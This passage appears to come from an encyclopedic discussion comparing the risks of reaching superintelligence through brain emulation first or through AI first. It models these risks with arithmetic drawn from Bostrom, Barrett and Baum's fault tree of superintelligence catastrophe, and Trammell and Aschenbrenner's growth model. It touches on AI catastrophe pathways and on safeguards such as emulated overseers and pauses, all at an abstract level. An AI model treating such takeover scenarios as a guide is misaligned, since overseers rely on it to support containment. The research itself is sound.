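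A low q may be hard to get without a high e. Someone would have to enforce a permanent, universal ban on building AI, and a government able to do this could also become a permanent tyranny. If reducing q to 50% raised e from 5% to 12%, T would be 16.4%, higher than in the original example. The ban would reduce the total risk only if it raised e by less than five percentage points.

A long pause shouldn't count as a low q either, though it might lower s. If de novo AI arrives two centuries after emulation, the second transition still happens, and the world has been exposed to other dangers in the meantime.

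### More steps on both paths

Emulation may also need help from limited AI, meaning systems that can do much of the research but are not superintelligent. If building and using them carries a 5% risk of its own, the total becomes

5% + 95% × 14.5% = 18.8%

Emulation first is still slightly safer than AI first, which has a 20% risk. Also adding a 3% waiting risk raises the emulation-first total to 21.2%, so the two additions together reverse the verdict, although neither would do so alone.

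But anybody who builds superintelligence will probably build limited AI first. If the AI-first estimate of 20% already includes this 5%, the remaining risk once limited AI exists is 15.8% for going straight to superintelligence and 14.5% for going through emulation. If the estimate leaves it out, the AI-first total is 24%, and emulation first is 5.2 points less risky. An estimate of a is hard to use unless its author says where the transition begins.

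There could be several more stages between limited AI and a mature superintelligence. Four steps with a risk of about 5.4% each give the same total risk as one step with a risk of 20%. Bostrom's diagram shows the AI-first order as a single arrow, but the arithmetic works for any number of steps, as long as the estimate covers all the risk up to the point where the danger has passed.

The early stages of AI development could also make later ones safer, as emulations are supposed to. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom assumed that safety work would speed up sharply for some weeks or months after the first system capable of becoming a full artificial general intelligence exists, because researchers could study that system directly. Safety progress would stay fast for about another year and then slow down. He found that a short pause at this point was often worthwhile, though he considered only the interests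 of people already alive.

Suppose limited AI carries a 5% risk and a pause of this kind cuts the remaining AI-first risk by a third, from 15.8% to 10.5%. The AI-first total then falls from 20% to 15%. If the same pause also cut s by a third, the emulation-first total would fall from 18.8% to 15.8%, and AI first would become the safer order. Anything that cuts the risk of both versions of the AI transition by the same proportion leaves less risk for emulations to reduce, while the risk of creating them stays the same.

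### Emulation as an alternative route

At least one published risk model treats emulation as an alternative to new AI designs rather than an earlier step. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces how smaller failures combine into a disaster. In this model, a catastrophe requires somebody to create a "seed AI" that can improve itself into a superintelligence. They could do this through whole brain emulation or through a de novo design, a category that includes neuromorphic AI.

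The tree has no probabilities and no second transition after emulation. Every catastrophe in it comes from a superintelligence, so it leaves out dangers such as a war between groups of emulations. If the branches don't affect one another, adding an emulation branch can only make catastrophe more likely, and no choice of probabilities could make emulation first look safer.

However, Barrett and Baum also mentioned mind uploading as a way to enhance humans so they could keep up with AI. They thought this could help contain an AI that improved slowly, but warned that enhanced humans might create an unsafe AI themselves, or that the technology might come too late. To compare the two orders, a modeller would have to connect this safety measure to the emulation branch and put the events in sequence. That connection would serve the same purpose as the difference between a and s in Bostrom's formula.

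Barrett and Baum were uncertain about the structure of the tree as well as the numbers. They didn't know whether an AI's makers would need safety measures both before and during its rapid improvement, or whether either would be enough. If each measure fails independently 30% of the time, the chance of disaster is 9% when one success is enough and 51% when both have to succeed. Similarly, emulated overseers might be a backup for other safeguards, or they might be useful only if the other safeguards also work. So even a fairly accurate estimate of the overseers' reliability could lead to a badly wrong estimate of s.

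### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) asked whether developing a series of new technologies faster makes an eventual catastrophe more likely. If doubling the pace doubles the danger per year, the total danger doesn't change, because the dangerous period lasts half as long. Faster development lowers the total danger if the yearly danger grows more slowly than the pace, and raises it if the yearly danger grows more quickly.

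In their model, the danger per year is proportional to the pace of development raised to a power, ζ. If safety policy stays the same, making development k times faster multiplies the cumulative danger by k to the power ζ − 1. Emulated researchers might speed up technology enormously. If they made the AI transition a thousand times faster, a risk that would otherwise be 20% would fall to about 5.5% with ζ at 0.8, or rise to about 59% with ζ at 1.2. Nobody knows ζ nearly accurately enough to choose between these results, and the model may not hold at such extreme speeds.

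Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that good policy makes faster progress safer in more cases. Technology makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Under the best policy, and once society is already making such sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers the total danger if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

Here β measures how steeply danger falls as people give up consumption, and γ, which must be above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If both were 2, faster progress would help whenever ζ was below 3. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero if risky technologies already exist.

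Both versions are about how fast society should move along a given path, and neither compares different orders of arrival. According to the 2024 version, speeding up vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. Putting emulation before AI would likewise change the timing of particular technologies rather than all of them. The argument about policy applies to this change only if governments can respond in time, and a government run by biological humans might have only weeks or months to deal with decades' worth of new technology.
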